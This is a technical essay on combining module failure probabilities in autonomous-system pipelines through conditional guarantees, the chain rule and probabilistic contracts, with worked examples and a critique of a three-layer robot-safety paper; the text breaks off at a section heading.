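# Conditional guarantees for module pipelines: combining failure probabilities by conditioning on upstream success

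## Modules, contracts and the chain rule

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a delivery robot, usually consists of several modules that run in sequence. A perception module uses camera images to estimate what surrounds the vehicle, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module steers and brakes. Each module can fail, and often a different team builds and tests each one. Whoever decides whether the vehicle may go on the road therefore needs a way to combine what the teams know about their modules into a probability that the whole chain works.

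With conditional guarantees, the engineer states how often each module succeeds in runs where every earlier module has succeeded, then multiplies these figures to get the probability that the whole pipeline succeeds. The chain rule of probability makes this multiplication valid even when module failures depend on each other, as they nearly always do in autonomous systems.

Two modules are enough to show most of the difficulties: an upstream camera-based perception module and a downstream controller that takes perception's output as its input. Real systems have more parts. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, describe a cycle of four components. A sensor observes the state of the system, a neural network estimates that state from the reading, a controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics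 of the vehicle turn the command into a new state. A run is one pass through such a cycle, in which perception produces an output, the controller acts on it, and the vehicle either stays safe or does not.

### Contracts and success events

A contract states what a module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Perception's contract might assume a clean, undamaged camera and guarantee an estimate of the distance to the car ahead that is accurate to within one metre. The controller's contract might assume an estimate of that accuracy and guarantee a safe gap. These contracts fit together because perception's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption. They would not fit if the controller needed an estimate accurate to within half a metre. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) gives the general rule that a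 module cannot require more than the module before it can provide.

A classical contract is either satisfied or not. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, gave an early probabilistic version, in which some input variables follow a probability distribution and others can take any value. They showed that these contracts still compose, so engineers can analyse reliability module by module. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) places the probability differently. It counts a run as satisfying a contract if the run meets the guarantee or breaks the assumption. This gives an implication guarantee, which is a different quantity from the conditional guarantee below.

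For the two-module pipeline, let upstream success, U, be the event that perception's output meets its specification, and let downstream success, D, be the event that the controller meets its own guarantee, so that the vehicle stays safe. Joint success is the event that both occur. The marginal probability of a module's success is its chance over all runs, whatever the other module did; P(U) and P(D) are marginals. The conditional probability P(D | U) is the chance of downstream success among the runs in which upstream success occurred:

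P(D | U) = P(U and D) / P(U).

A conditional guarantee is a lower bound on this quantity.

### Why the failures depend on each other

Some conditions make both perception and control harder. A low sun dazzles the camera and other drivers, who brake late and leave the controller less room. The runs in which perception is most likely to fail are therefore also runs in which the controller is most likely to fail, even with an accurate estimate.

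Lighting can have a very large effect on perception alone. Watson and colleagues tested TaxiNet, a Boeing perception network for guiding aircraft along taxiways, and report that it estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of the images in a bright dataset and 53.87% in a dark one. They build a separate model of perception for each lighting condition, because a model that pools the two can be too coarse for a precise analysis.

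In October 2024 NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began to investigate how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, responds to reduced visibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency tells Tesla that it has upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is a stage of investigation and not a finding of defect. According to the agency's account of the crashes, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In at least some of the crashes, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Following the vehicle ahead and detecting that the cameras have degraded are separate jobs, but the same glare or fog seems to have caused both to fail.

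Modules that share a component can fail together, just as modules exposed to the same weather can. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, consider robots whose plans come from a large language model and pass through three layers of checks. The user layer compares each plan with instructions and policy, the operational layer checks whether the robot is certified for its type of surroundings, and the functional layer constrains the robot's motion. If several layers rely on the same language model, a single adversarial prompt may cause all of those layers to fail at once.

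Dependence also arises because the controller uses perception's output, and it would remain even if the sky never changed. *Pacti* (2023), a paper on contract-based design, includes this dependence in the controller's contract. The contract's input is perception's true positive rate (TP), the share of objects of a given class that perception labels correctly. Its output is a linear lower bound, m × TP + b, on the probability that the vehicle meets a safety property. To find the bound, the paper fixes TP and computes the probability of safety from a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with set probabilities. These probabilities are derived from a table of perception's correct and mistaken labels. The paper also works backwards from the contracts for the whole system and the controller to compute the specification that perception has to meet.

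### A running example

Take an invented set of 10,000 runs, 9,000 of them in clear light and 1,000 in glare.

| Condition | Runs | Perception succeeds | Of these, safe | Of these, unsafe | Perception fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 8,910 | 8,901 | 9 | 90 |
| Glare | 1,000 | 800 | 760 | 40 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,710 | 9,661 | 49 | 290 |

Of the 290 runs in which perception fails, 145 are still safe. The probabilities follow by counting:

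- Upstream success: P(U) = 9,710 / 10,000 = 0.971.
- Downstream success given upstream success: P(D | U) = 9,661 / 9,710 = 0.99495.
- Joint success: P(U and D) = 9,661 / 10,000 = 0.9661.
- Overall safety: P(D) = (9,661 + 145) / 10,000 = 0.9806.

Overall safety is higher than joint success because a run sometimes ends safely even when perception fails, through luck or a cautious controller. It is lower than P(D | U) because it also includes the 290 runs in which perception failed, and only half of those ended safely.

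Both sources of dependence contribute to these figures, and we can roughly separate them. Suppose lighting were the only link, so that the controller went wrong at the same rate after a perception failure as after a perception success in the same light, which is 9 times in 8,910 when clear and 40 times in 800 in glare. The 290 perception failures would then include about ten unsafe runs, nearly all in glare. The example has 145, so most of the excess comes from the controller acting on bad estimates.

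### What the marginals alone can tell

Now suppose the two teams report only their marginals, 0.971 and 0.9806. A common shortcut is to treat the failures as independent and multiply the marginals, which gives 0.971 × 0.9806 = 0.9522. This understates joint success by about 139 runs in 10,000.

The reason is how often the two problems overlap. Perception fails in 290 runs and the vehicle is unsafe in 194. If no run had both problems, 10,000 − 290 − 194 = 9,516 runs would have neither, and each run with both adds one to that number. If the two were independent, about six runs would have both. In fact 145 do, so 9,516 + 145 = 9,661 runs have neither.

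It would be a mistake to infer that the product errs on the safe side. Failures can also avoid each other, as they might if the car slowed to a crawl whenever its cameras degraded. With no overlap at all, joint success would be 0.9516, which is below the product. The only safe figure to draw from the marginals is therefore the floor

P(U and D) ≥ P(U) + P(D) − 1 = 0.9516.

For a longer chain, the lower bound on the probability that every module succeeds is one minus the sum of the modules' failure probabilities, or zero if that is negative. This bound goes back to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet, and it cannot be raised without further information. The upper bound is the smallest of the modules' success probabilities. Two modules with success probabilities of 0.971 and 0.9806 can therefore have any joint success probability between 0.9516 and 0.971. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs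 of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, proves sharp bounds for the more general event that at least k out of n events occur by constructing the distributions that attain them. The lower bound above is the case in which k equals n.

The product exceeds the floor by exactly (1 − P(U)) × (1 − P(D)), which is about six runs in 10,000 here. This gain is too small to justify assuming independence, which is hard to defend.

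For two modules, the marginals and the probability that both fail give the exact probability that both succeed. For three, the probability that all three fail is also needed. Bensalem and colleagues give their layers illustrative marginal success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which yield a floor of 0.770 and a product of 0.787. They then add to the floor the probability that each pair of layers fails together, 0.02 for each of the three pairs, and present the result, 0.830, as a better lower bound. But it is an upper bound, because the sum counts runs in which all three layers fail as successes. They put the probability of such a run at 0.004, so the exact value is 0.826.

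### The chain rule

For two modules the chain rule states that

P(U and D) = P(U) P(D | U).

The chain rule follows from multiplying both sides of the definition of conditional probability by P(U). In the running example, 0.971 × 0.99495 gives 0.9661, because the 9,710 in the numerator of the first fraction cancels the 9,710 in the denominator of the second.

For three modules with success events S₁, S₂ and S₃,

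P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃) = P(S₁) P(S₂ | S₁) P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂).

When each conditional probability is written as a ratio, the product simplifies to the left-hand side. The conditioning events must have positive probability, a requirement easily met by modules that mostly work. The last factor is easier to get wrong because it must condition on the success of both earlier modules. P(S₃ | S₂) can replace it only if, given S₂, S₁ does not change the probability of S₃. Glare that impairs all three modules would violate this condition.

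Lower bounds can also be multiplied, because no factor is negative. If the perception team establishes that P(U) is at least 0.97 and the control team establishes that P(D | U) is at least 0.994, the probability of joint success is at least 0.96418. The probability that a run is safe has the same lower bound, because every run with joint success is safe.

The chain rule does not assume independence. The conditional factor P(D | U) accounts for any dependence between D and U, and it equals P(D) in the special case where they are independent. The marginals-only floor does not assume independence either. Bensalem and colleagues prefer the chain rule because its factors follow the order in which the layers run and correspond to the layers' conditional guarantees.

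The chain rule assumes that all the factors describe the same distribution of runs. Suppose the perception team tests in all conditions and reports 0.971, while the control team tests only in clear light and reports 8,901 / 8,910 = 0.999. Both reports are correct, but their product, 0.970, overstates joint success by 39 runs in 10,000 because the factors describe different populations and their counts do not cancel. A change in the mix of conditions after testing can cause a similar error.

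Mismatches of this kind are easy to overlook, even in a worked example. With illustrative conditional probabilities of 0.94 for the operational layer and 0.96 for the functional layer, Bensalem and colleagues use the chain rule to obtain 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. Their other exact formula gave 0.826 for the same event, so no single distribution can have all the properties they list. Marginals of 0.95 and 0.90 with a joint failure rate of 0.02 give a probability of 0.87 that the user and operational layers both succeed, so the conditional probability should be 0.87 / 0.95 = 0.916, not 0.94. The error matters little in an illustration, but a safety case that takes its factors from separate test campaigns could contain the same error, and there may be no second formula to check the result against.

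### Three positions and three disputed points

Even when the factors are consistent, their product may not be the right guarantee to ask for. The argument for conditional guarantees is that each team can certify its own factor and the product stays valid when the modules' failures are dependent. A worst-case guarantee is stricter, since it requires the controller to be safe for every output that meets perception's specification, however rare. A third option is to run the modules together and measure the whole system, which gives P(D) directly and counts as successes the 145 runs that the vehicle survived after perception had failed.

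Much of the disagreement is about how far a conditional guarantee can be trusted outside the tests that produced it. Engineers estimate it on typical upstream outputs, but the outputs that matter most may be untypical. A contract that records only success or failure also omits the size of an upstream error, which may determine whether the controller corrects the error or makes it worse. Time matters too, because a car on an hour's drive repeats the cycle of perception and control many thousands of times, and its earlier errors affect what the camera sees next.

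## Two ways to put a probability into a contract

No real controller keeps a safe gap in every run, even when perception's estimate is accurate, so its contract needs a probability. Engineers can add one in two ways. A conditional guarantee bounds P(D | U), the share of safe runs among those in which perception succeeded. An implication guarantee bounds P(not U, or D), the share of all runs in which perception fails or the vehicle is safe. The two are easy to confuse because both can be read as "if perception succeeds, the vehicle is safe with probability 0.99", but they combine with P(U) differently.

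### Multiplying and adding

Runs with upstream success either end safely or do not, so

P(U and D) = P(U) − P(U and not D).

The last term covers exactly the runs that violate the implication, and its value is therefore 1 − P(not U, or D). Substituting this gives

P(U and D) = P(U) + P(not U, or D) − 1.

The chain rule gives the same quantity, P(U and D), as P(U) P(D | U). Multiplying P(U) by the conditional probability is therefore exact, as is adding P(U) to the implication probability and subtracting one. In the running example, perception succeeds but the outcome is unsafe in 49 of the 10,000 runs, so P(not U, or D) is 0.9951. Adding gives 0.971 + 0.9951 − 1 = 0.9661, which matches the chain rule's product.

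The sum looks like the floor that the marginals provide, P(U) + P(D) − 1, but here it is an equality. A run in which perception fails satisfies the implication automatically, so the 290 perception failures and the 49 violations cannot overlap. Together they make 339 runs without joint success. The same bookkeeping works for a longer chain if the engineer charges each failed run to the first module that failed:

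P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃) = 1 − P(not S₁) − P(S₁ and not S₂) − P(S₁ and S₂ and not S₃).

This makes the implication form convenient for dividing a total failure budget among teams. With this form, a tester can also score every run as a pass or a fail, as *ScenicProver* does, whereas a conditional estimate uses only the runs in which perception succeeded.

### When upstream success is rare

That convenience has a price. Rearranging the definitions gives

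P(not U, or D) = 1 − P(U) × (1 − P(D | U)),

so the implication probability is never lower than the conditional one, and the gap widens as upstream success becomes rarer. Suppose that in thick fog perception meets its specification in only a tenth of runs, and that the vehicle stays safe in only half of those. Of 1,000 runs, 100 have upstream success and 50 of these are unsafe. The other 950 satisfy the implication, 900 of them merely because perception failed.

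| | Running example | Thick fog |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 0.971 | 0.1 |
| P(D given U) | 0.99495 | 0.5 |
| P(not U, or D) | 0.9951 | 0.95 |
| Joint success | 0.9661 | 0.05 |
| P(U) × P(not U, or D), a mistake | 0.9662 | 0.095 |

A control team could truthfully report 0.95 for a controller that fails half the time when perception works. If the integrator reads that figure as a conditional guarantee and multiplies it by P(U), the product is nearly twice the true probability of joint success. The overstatement is always (1 − P(U)) × (1 − P(not U, or D)). In the running example it is about 1.4 runs in 10,000, so on a system whose perception usually works, a team could make this mistake for years without noticing.

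When perception succeeds even less often, the implication guarantee places no constraint on the controller. If perception succeeds in 5% of runs, every controller satisfies the implication with probability at least 0.95, including one that crashes whenever it receives an accurate estimate. The implication probability can also fall when the controller has not changed. Suppose better cameras raise P(U) in fog from 0.1 to 0.9, and the controller still fails in half of the runs with an accurate estimate. The implication probability then drops from 0.95 to 0.55.

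A conditional guarantee of at least c implies an implication guarantee of at least c, whatever P(U) may be. The reverse conversion needs a lower bound on upstream success. If P(U) is at least u and the implication probability is at least i, then

P(D | U) ≥ 1 − (1 − i) / u.

For the fog figures this gives 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, but without u it gives no bound. An engineer who does not know which form a report uses should add the failure probabilities, because using a conditional probability in the sum can only make the answer too low. The loss is small in the running example, where the sum gives 0.96595. In fog the sum gives a negative number, which is a safe lower bound but too low to be useful.

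### Composition in the formal theories

Computer scientists have built several formal theories of probabilistic contracts, but few use either form exactly as described so far. These theories usually require a guarantee to hold across many possible upstream behaviours, which removes the fog problem in a different way.

Delahaye and Caillaud use the implication form. They rewrite each contract so that its guarantee becomes "the guarantee holds or the assumption fails", and they give each implementation a level, the probability that it satisfies the rewritten contract. Under their composition theorem, if two implementations satisfy their contracts at levels β₁ and β₂, the pair satisfies the combined contract at level β₁β₂. Multiplying the levels this way seems to conflict with the fog example.

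It is valid because their level is a stricter quantity than P(not U, or D). The level is the probability of drawing random inputs for which the module behaves correctly for every value of its non-deterministic inputs, which are those without a probability distribution. Perception's output counts as non-deterministic for the controller, so the controller's level has to cover accurate estimates, however rarely perception supplies them. In fog, the controller could therefore reach a level of at most 0.5.

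The theorem also requires the two contracts to have separate random inputs and combines their distributions as a product, so the inputs are independent. An engineer therefore cannot directly compose perception's contract with a controller contract that treats perception's output as random. Delahaye and Caillaud solve this by making the controller's input non-deterministic and adding a wrapper, a small component that passes on either a random value or perception's actual output.

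The separation weakens the guarantee in the running example, where lighting affects both modules but cannot be a random input to both contracts. The better choice is to keep lighting random for perception and let it take any value for the controller. The controller's level then cannot exceed 0.95, its success rate in glare, so the product is at most 0.971 × 0.95 = 0.922, well below the true 0.9661.

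Instead of using the theorem, an engineer could leave lighting random in both contracts and add the modules' failure probabilities. This is safe without independence, because the probability that a draw is bad for at least one module is at most (1 − β₁) + (1 − β₂). The controller's level is then at best 0.9 × 0.99899 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9941, which gives a combined floor of 0.9651. So when modules share a strong common cause, adding can give a much better floor than multiplying under rules that exclude that cause.

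The 2008 theory covers reliability. Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay (2011), in *Probabilistic contracts*, also cover availability and show that classical verification methods can check whether a system satisfies a contract and whether one contract refines another. A contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so it can replace the other.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, attach a probability to both the assumption and the guarantee. Their models contain random steps and open choices. A scheduler, which they call an adversary, is a rule that settles the open choices based on what has happened so far in the run. Their basic query is whether, for every scheduler under which the assumption A holds with probability at least p, the guarantee G holds with probability at least q. This is an implication between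 two marginal probabilities, rather than the probability P(D | U) or P(not U, or D), and no single run can satisfy or violate it.

If the upstream component satisfies A with probability at least p in any environment, and the downstream component passes the query with p and q, then the combined system satisfies G with probability at least q, without further arithmetic. In the paper's example, a component that switches off a device should send a warning before the shutdown signal, but omits it with probability 0.2. The device always powers down correctly if it has received the warning, and does so 90% of the time if it has not. With p = 0.8, the highest q for which the query holds is 0.98, because a scheduler that sends the warning with probability exactly 0.8 produces a failure with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

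If U is the warning and D is a correct shutdown, the chain rule gives a joint success probability of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. This is a much weaker lower bound on P(D) than 0.98 because it excludes correct shutdowns that happen without a warning. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' query includes them because it bounds P(D) directly. However, the downstream analysis must then include a model of what the device does when the assumption fails, which a conditional guarantee omits.

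Rare upstream success also cannot inflate this kind of guarantee. An assumption that upstream succeeds "with probability at least 0.1" is still met when that probability is one, so the downstream component has to meet its guarantee in that case too. If the environment can always supply an accurate estimate, a controller that is safe after only half of the accurate estimates cannot guarantee safety with a probability q above 0.5.

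Choosing A and p by hand takes skill. In *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker automate the choice with an algorithm that proposes an assumption, tests it with a model checker and revises it using the counterexamples. Their method can also compute the highest q for a given p, or the lowest p that guarantees a given q. Sometimes no p works, because the downstream component violates its guarantee under some scheduler even when the assumption holds with certainty. The composition rule is also incomplete, meaning that some true properties of the combined system have no suitable assumption. In those cases the method returns lower and upper bounds on the minimum probability that the system satisfies G.

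*Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, by Hampus and Nyberg, defines the contract most similar to the conditional guarantee. It has an assumption, a guarantee and a probability bound, and a module meets it if the bound holds separately for every input trace that satisfies the assumption. A trace is a complete record of how the inputs change over time. P(D | U) averages over accepted outputs, so good performance on some can offset poor performance on others, which this contract does not allow. To compose two modules, Hampus and Nyberg integrate the downstream probability over the traces that the upstream module produces, which is the chain rule for a continuous range of outputs.

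Their algorithm for checking a set of contracts against a system requirement is less strict than the definition. It sorts traces into finitely many classes by which assumptions and guarantees they satisfy, and it requires each bound to hold only on average over all traces that satisfy the assumption. If no assignment of probabilities to the classes meets the component contracts while breaking the system requirement, the requirement follows. If such an assignment exists, the algorithm returns "unknown", since the stricter definition might still rule it out.

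Their example of two power generators shows how much can be lost by averaging. The main generator runs for the first six hours with probability at least 0.7. If it runs for at least the first three hours, then with probability at least 0.8 the backup covers the two hours after the main generator first drops out. The system must provide power for seven hours with probability above 0.45. Under the trace-by-trace definition, the backup's 0.8 applies to every trace in which the main generator lasts six hours, so the system has power for seven hours with probability at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

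That product is not valid when only average figures are used. Suppose that in 100 runs the main generator always lasts at least three hours, and lasts six hours in 70 of them. The backup works in 80 runs, as its average requires, but its 20 failures may all occur in the 70 long runs. In the other 30 runs, the main generator might stop after four hours and the backup after six. Only 50 runs then have power for seven hours. The algorithm can therefore confirm the requirement of 0.45, but it would return "unknown" for a requirement of 0.55, even though the contracts guarantee it.

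Multiplying the two probabilities failed because the backup's contract conditions on three hours of power and the main generator's contract guarantees six. The chain rule needs P(D | U) for the exact event U that the upstream contract bounds, and an average over a wider class of inputs may hide poor performance on the narrower one. The calculation can therefore fail even when a module assumes less than it receives, which designers usually welcome because it leaves some margin. The same error would occur if the control team tested with estimates accurate to within two metres and perception guaranteed one.

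An implication guarantee still works when the assumption A is wider than U. Every run in U then satisfies A, so any run that satisfies "not A, or D" also satisfies "not U, or D", and the sum remains a valid lower bound. For the generators, the sum is 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5, which equals the worst case above.

Other theories differ mainly in the systems they can describe. Hampus and Nyberg note that the stochastic contracts of Nuzzo and colleagues (2019) form a compositional theory that can check refinement but assumes discrete time. Gössler, Xu and Girault (2010), in *Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design*, base their contracts on interactive Markov chains, which combine nondeterministic choices with random delays whose remaining length does not depend on the time already waited. Hampus and Nyberg's own theory, in *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, requires neither discrete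 time nor such delays. They also give inference rules for proving that component contracts together ensure a system contract, and illustrate them with an automatic emergency braking system.

### When the environment makes choices

The running example fixes the share of runs in glare at one in ten. Often nobody can justify such a figure, and the engineer prefers to treat lighting as a choice the environment makes. P(D | U) is then 0.95 if the environment always chooses glare, 0.99899 if it always chooses clear light, and a value in between if it mixes them. P(U) likewise ranges from 0.8 to 0.99.

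A floor on joint success is still available. Under any one scheduler the probabilities are ordinary probabilities and the chain rule holds, so joint success equals that scheduler's P(U) times its P(D | U). Neither factor can be lower than its own minimum over all schedulers, and neither is negative. Therefore

P(U and D) ≥ min P(U) × min P(D | U)

under every scheduler. The product of the minima is a valid floor even if no scheduler attains both minima at once. In the running example glare attains both, so the floor of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 is also the true worst case. It holds for any mixture of glare and clear light, which the figure of 0.9661 does not.

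The floor is too low when different choices produce the two minima. In an invented third condition, dense traffic in clear light, perception succeeds with probability 0.99, but the controller then stays safe with probability only 0.9.

| Environment's choice | P(U) | P(D given U) | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear light | 0.99 | 0.99899 | 0.989 |
| Glare | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Dense traffic | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.891 |

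The product of the minima is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, but no choice or mixture of choices brings joint success below 0.76. The product is lower because it combines perception under one condition with traffic under another. Analysing each condition separately and taking the lowest joint probability would raise the bound to 0.76, but the teams would have to agree on a list of conditions and report a figure for each.

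Adding the minimum P(U) to the minimum implication probability and subtracting 1 also gives a valid floor, but never a higher one than the product. The implication probability is lowest here in dense traffic, at 1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.901, so the sum gives 0.8 + 0.901 − 1 = 0.701. The sum subtracts the largest share of runs that any scheduler can turn into violations, and that share is usually largest where perception often succeeds. The product applies the worst conditional failure rate only to the smallest P(U).

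All of this assumes that the control team has minimised over everything the environment can do, including its effects on perception. Suppose that lighting is random again, with nine clear runs for every one in glare, but that the environment can now blind the camera depending on the lighting. If it does so in every clear run, perception succeeds only in 800 of the glare runs, and 760 of those are safe. P(D | U) falls from 0.99495 to 0.95 with no change to the controller, because it no longer counts the easier, clear runs. The implication probability rises from 0.9951 to 0.9960, because there are now only 40 violations. A control team that tested with the camera always working would have missed the lower conditional probability.

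Since a scheduler can change both the numerator and the denominator of P(D | U), minimising the ratio directly is awkward. To confirm that it never falls below a proposed bound c, an engineer can check instead that

P(U and not D) ≤ (1 − c) × P(U)

under every scheduler. This version also copes with a scheduler under which perception never succeeds. P(D | U) is then undefined, but both sides of the inequality are zero. Such a scheduler still ruins the guarantee for the whole chain, because it brings the minimum of P(U), and with it the floor, down to zero.

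The result also depends on what information the environment's choices can use. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' schedulers can use only the history of the run so far. Delahaye and Caillaud's level counts a random draw as good only if the module behaves correctly for every choice, as if the environment's choices could depend on all the random draws, including future ones. For example, suppose a vehicle swerves left or right with equal probability, and the environment places an obstacle on one side. If the obstacle must be placed before the swerve, the vehicle escapes half the time. Delahaye and Caillaud's level is zero, because for either swerve there is a placement that causes a crash. Their levels are therefore safe to use against any scheduler, but they can be far lower than the worst result possible with a scheduler that uses only the history.

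## The case for multiplying conditional guarantees

Perception finishes before the controller starts, so the perception team can certify P(U) without knowing how the controller works. The control team can certify P(D | U) by giving the controller accurate estimates and counting how often the vehicle stays safe. Each team can use the method that suits its module, perhaps labelled photographs for perception and a mathematical proof for the controller. The product of the two probabilities is valid however strongly the modules' failures depend on each other, provided that both probabilities describe the same population of runs.

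Marginal probabilities also let the teams work separately, but in the running example they guarantee a joint success probability of only 0.9516. Multiplying the conditional guarantees by the chain rule gives 0.9661, and nobody has to model how glare affects both modules at once. The teams can also use the two factors to see where improvement would help. While perception succeeds in 97.1% of runs, even a perfect controller cannot raise joint success above 0.971.

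### Event trees in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have multiplied conditional probabilities in this way for half a century. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, introduced the combination of event trees and fault trees that regulators and plant operators still use. *Event tree*, a definition by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a diagram that starts from an initiating event and branches according to whether each plant system succeeds or fails. Every path ends in safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. The analyst assigns a probability to each branch and multiplies the probabilities along each path.

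The textbook tree for a loss of coolant starts with a pipe break and then branches on electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactive material and the containment building. The cooling pumps run on electricity, so they will probably work on the branch with power and cannot work on the branch without it. A single success rate for the pumps would be wrong on both branches, so the analyst uses a different conditional probability on each.

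A tutorial by Schematex shows the arithmetic with invented figures. A plant loses its primary cooling water 0.04 times a year. The automatic transfer to a standby supply then fails with probability 0.05, the standby equipment fails to start with probability 0.10, and the flow is too low with probability 0.20. The path on which all three safeguards work therefore occurs 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.02736 times a year. The tutorial assumes independent branches for simplicity, but notes that NRC guidance allows a branch probability to depend on the path that leads to it. In that case, 0.10 must be the standby equipment's failure rate after a successful transfer, not its average failure rate over all attempts to start it.

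Analysts rarely have enough accidents to count, so they calculate many branch probabilities from what they know about the equipment. According to *Risk-Informed Regulation for Technical Staff*, an NRC training course, event trees model the sequence of events and fault trees model the failure of each protective function, including its dependence on other equipment. A fault tree breaks one failure down into combinations of component failures. The course also requires success criteria based on engineering analysis, such as two of three pumps running by the time the reactor needs them. These criteria work like the guarantee in a contract, because they reduce a complicated physical outcome to a yes or no that the next branch can depend on.

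A chain of conditional guarantees covers only one path through an event tree, the one on which every module succeeds. A full tree for the running example also follows the runs in which perception fails:

P(D) = 0.971 × 0.99495 + 0.029 × 0.5 = 0.9806.

A team that has only conditional guarantees doesn't have the 0.5, so it must count all 290 perception failures as unsafe. Nuclear analysts study the failure branches closely because some end in core damage and backup systems exist to interrupt them. The precedent therefore supports the multiplication, but it also suggests that a serious safety analysis should cover the failure branches too.

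### Three layers for a care-home robot

Bensalem and colleagues make the most explicit recent case for the chain rule. In their example, a caregiver tells a service robot in a care home to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model turns this instruction into a plan, which must pass the user, operational and functional layers.

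Each layer works with information that the layer before it did not have. The user layer receives the instruction, the policies and the caregiver's role, but no sensor data. It rejects a plan that would take the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer also uses a sensor-based estimate of the surroundings. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer also uses the robot's actual motion, so it can stop the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limit the force of its arm during a handover. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, and the factors of the chain rule follow the same order.

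They also claim that no design with fewer than three stages can produce these factors as separately auditable figures. If an engineer merges the operational and functional layers, the verdict on the robot's surroundings changes as the robot moves, and the functional layer's probability no longer has a fixed event to condition on. This is a good argument about auditing, but it does not show that the conditional probability disappears. An analyst who replays finished runs can still label each one by whether the surroundings stayed within the certified limits, then count how often the motion was safe in the runs where they did. The merged design does lose a verdict made before the robot moves, which a separate team could check and the functional layer could rely on.

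The paper gives four formulas, B1 to B4, for the probability that all three guarantees hold, and compares them with the product of the marginal success probabilities. These marginals are 0.95 for the user layer, 0.90 for the operational layer and 0.92 for the functional layer.

| Formula | Further inputs | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1: sum of the marginals minus 2 | None | 0.770 | Lower bound |
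| B2: B1 plus the pairwise co-failure rates | 0.02 for each pair | 0.830 | Upper bound, presented as a lower one |
| B3: inclusion–exclusion | As B2, and 0.004 for all three failing | 0.826 | Exact |
| B4: chain rule | Conditionals of 0.94 and 0.96 | 0.857 | Exact, but for different probabilities |
| Product of the marginals | Independence | 0.787 | Exact only if the layers are independent |

Bensalem and colleagues call these inputs illustrative and tie them loosely to published results. For the user layer, they cite a guardrail that recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules and another that prevented every hazardous action in tests on embodied agents. For the operational layer, they cite language models that missed 12.24% of direct out-of-domain queries and 70.72% of adversarial ones. They give no comparable rate for the functional layer. They describe the gap of seven percentage points between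 0.857 and 0.787 as the possible benefit of upstream layers filtering out plans that would cause trouble later, but say only measurement can show whether a real system gains it.

### Checking the figures

The results 0.826 and 0.857 cannot both hold for one robot, because the conditional probability of 0.94 implies a different co-failure rate from the one in the other formulas. With that conditional, the first two layers both succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893. Their separate failure rates are 0.05 and 0.10, so they must fail together with probability

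0.893 − (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.043.

The other formulas use 0.02, which would make the conditional 0.916. A co-failure rate of 0.043 is also a strong assumption because the user layer fails in only 5% of runs, so 86% of its failures would have to coincide with an operational failure.

The conditionals of 0.94 and 0.96 are compatible with the three marginals but conflict with the co-failure rates. If the engineer keeps those rates, the consistent factors are 0.95, 0.916 and 0.949 (0.826 / 0.87), and their product is 0.826, the same as B3. The gain over assuming independence then falls from seven percentage points to about four.

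B2 is too high because it counts a run in which all three layers fail as a success. B1 subtracts such a run once for each of the three layers, and the three pairwise rates each add it back once.

The paper varies the pairwise rate and describes B2 as a valid lower bound up to a rate of 0.077. This is false at a rate of 0.05, the highest possible when one layer fails in only 5% of runs. At that rate, B2 gives 0.770 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.92, which exceeds the operational layer's own success probability of 0.90. The true value is 0.87.

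A small change gives a correct lower bound. For three layers, the engineer adds back only the two largest of the three pairwise failure rates. A run in which all three layers fail is then subtracted three times and added back twice, so it still counts as one failure. With pairwise rates of 0.02, the bound is 0.770 + 0.04 = 0.81. The probability of a triple failure can be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, so the true value lies between 0.81 and 0.83. The chain-rule figure of 0.857 is above this range.

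If each layer's marginal failure rate is fixed, a higher co-failure rate lowers the probability that at least one layer fails, because the same number of layer failures falls on fewer runs. Yet Bensalem and colleagues also warn that a higher co-failure rate makes B2 look better while the true risk increases. Simultaneous failures do raise the risk when one layer backs up another, but their definition of safety requires all three guarantees to hold, so a run with one failed layer already counts as unsafe.

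These errors came from inconsistent inputs, so they do not weaken the chain rule. A safety team that has both marginal and conditional failure probabilities could routinely calculate the co-failure rates they imply and compare those rates with its test records.

The paper's point about weak layers still holds after the correction. If worn sensors reduce the operational layer's success probability to 0.75, and its conditional probability falls in proportion from 0.94 to 0.783, the chain-rule result drops from 0.857 to 0.714. Even with both other factors raised to 0.99, the result is only 0.768.

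### Multiplying the chances that an error survives

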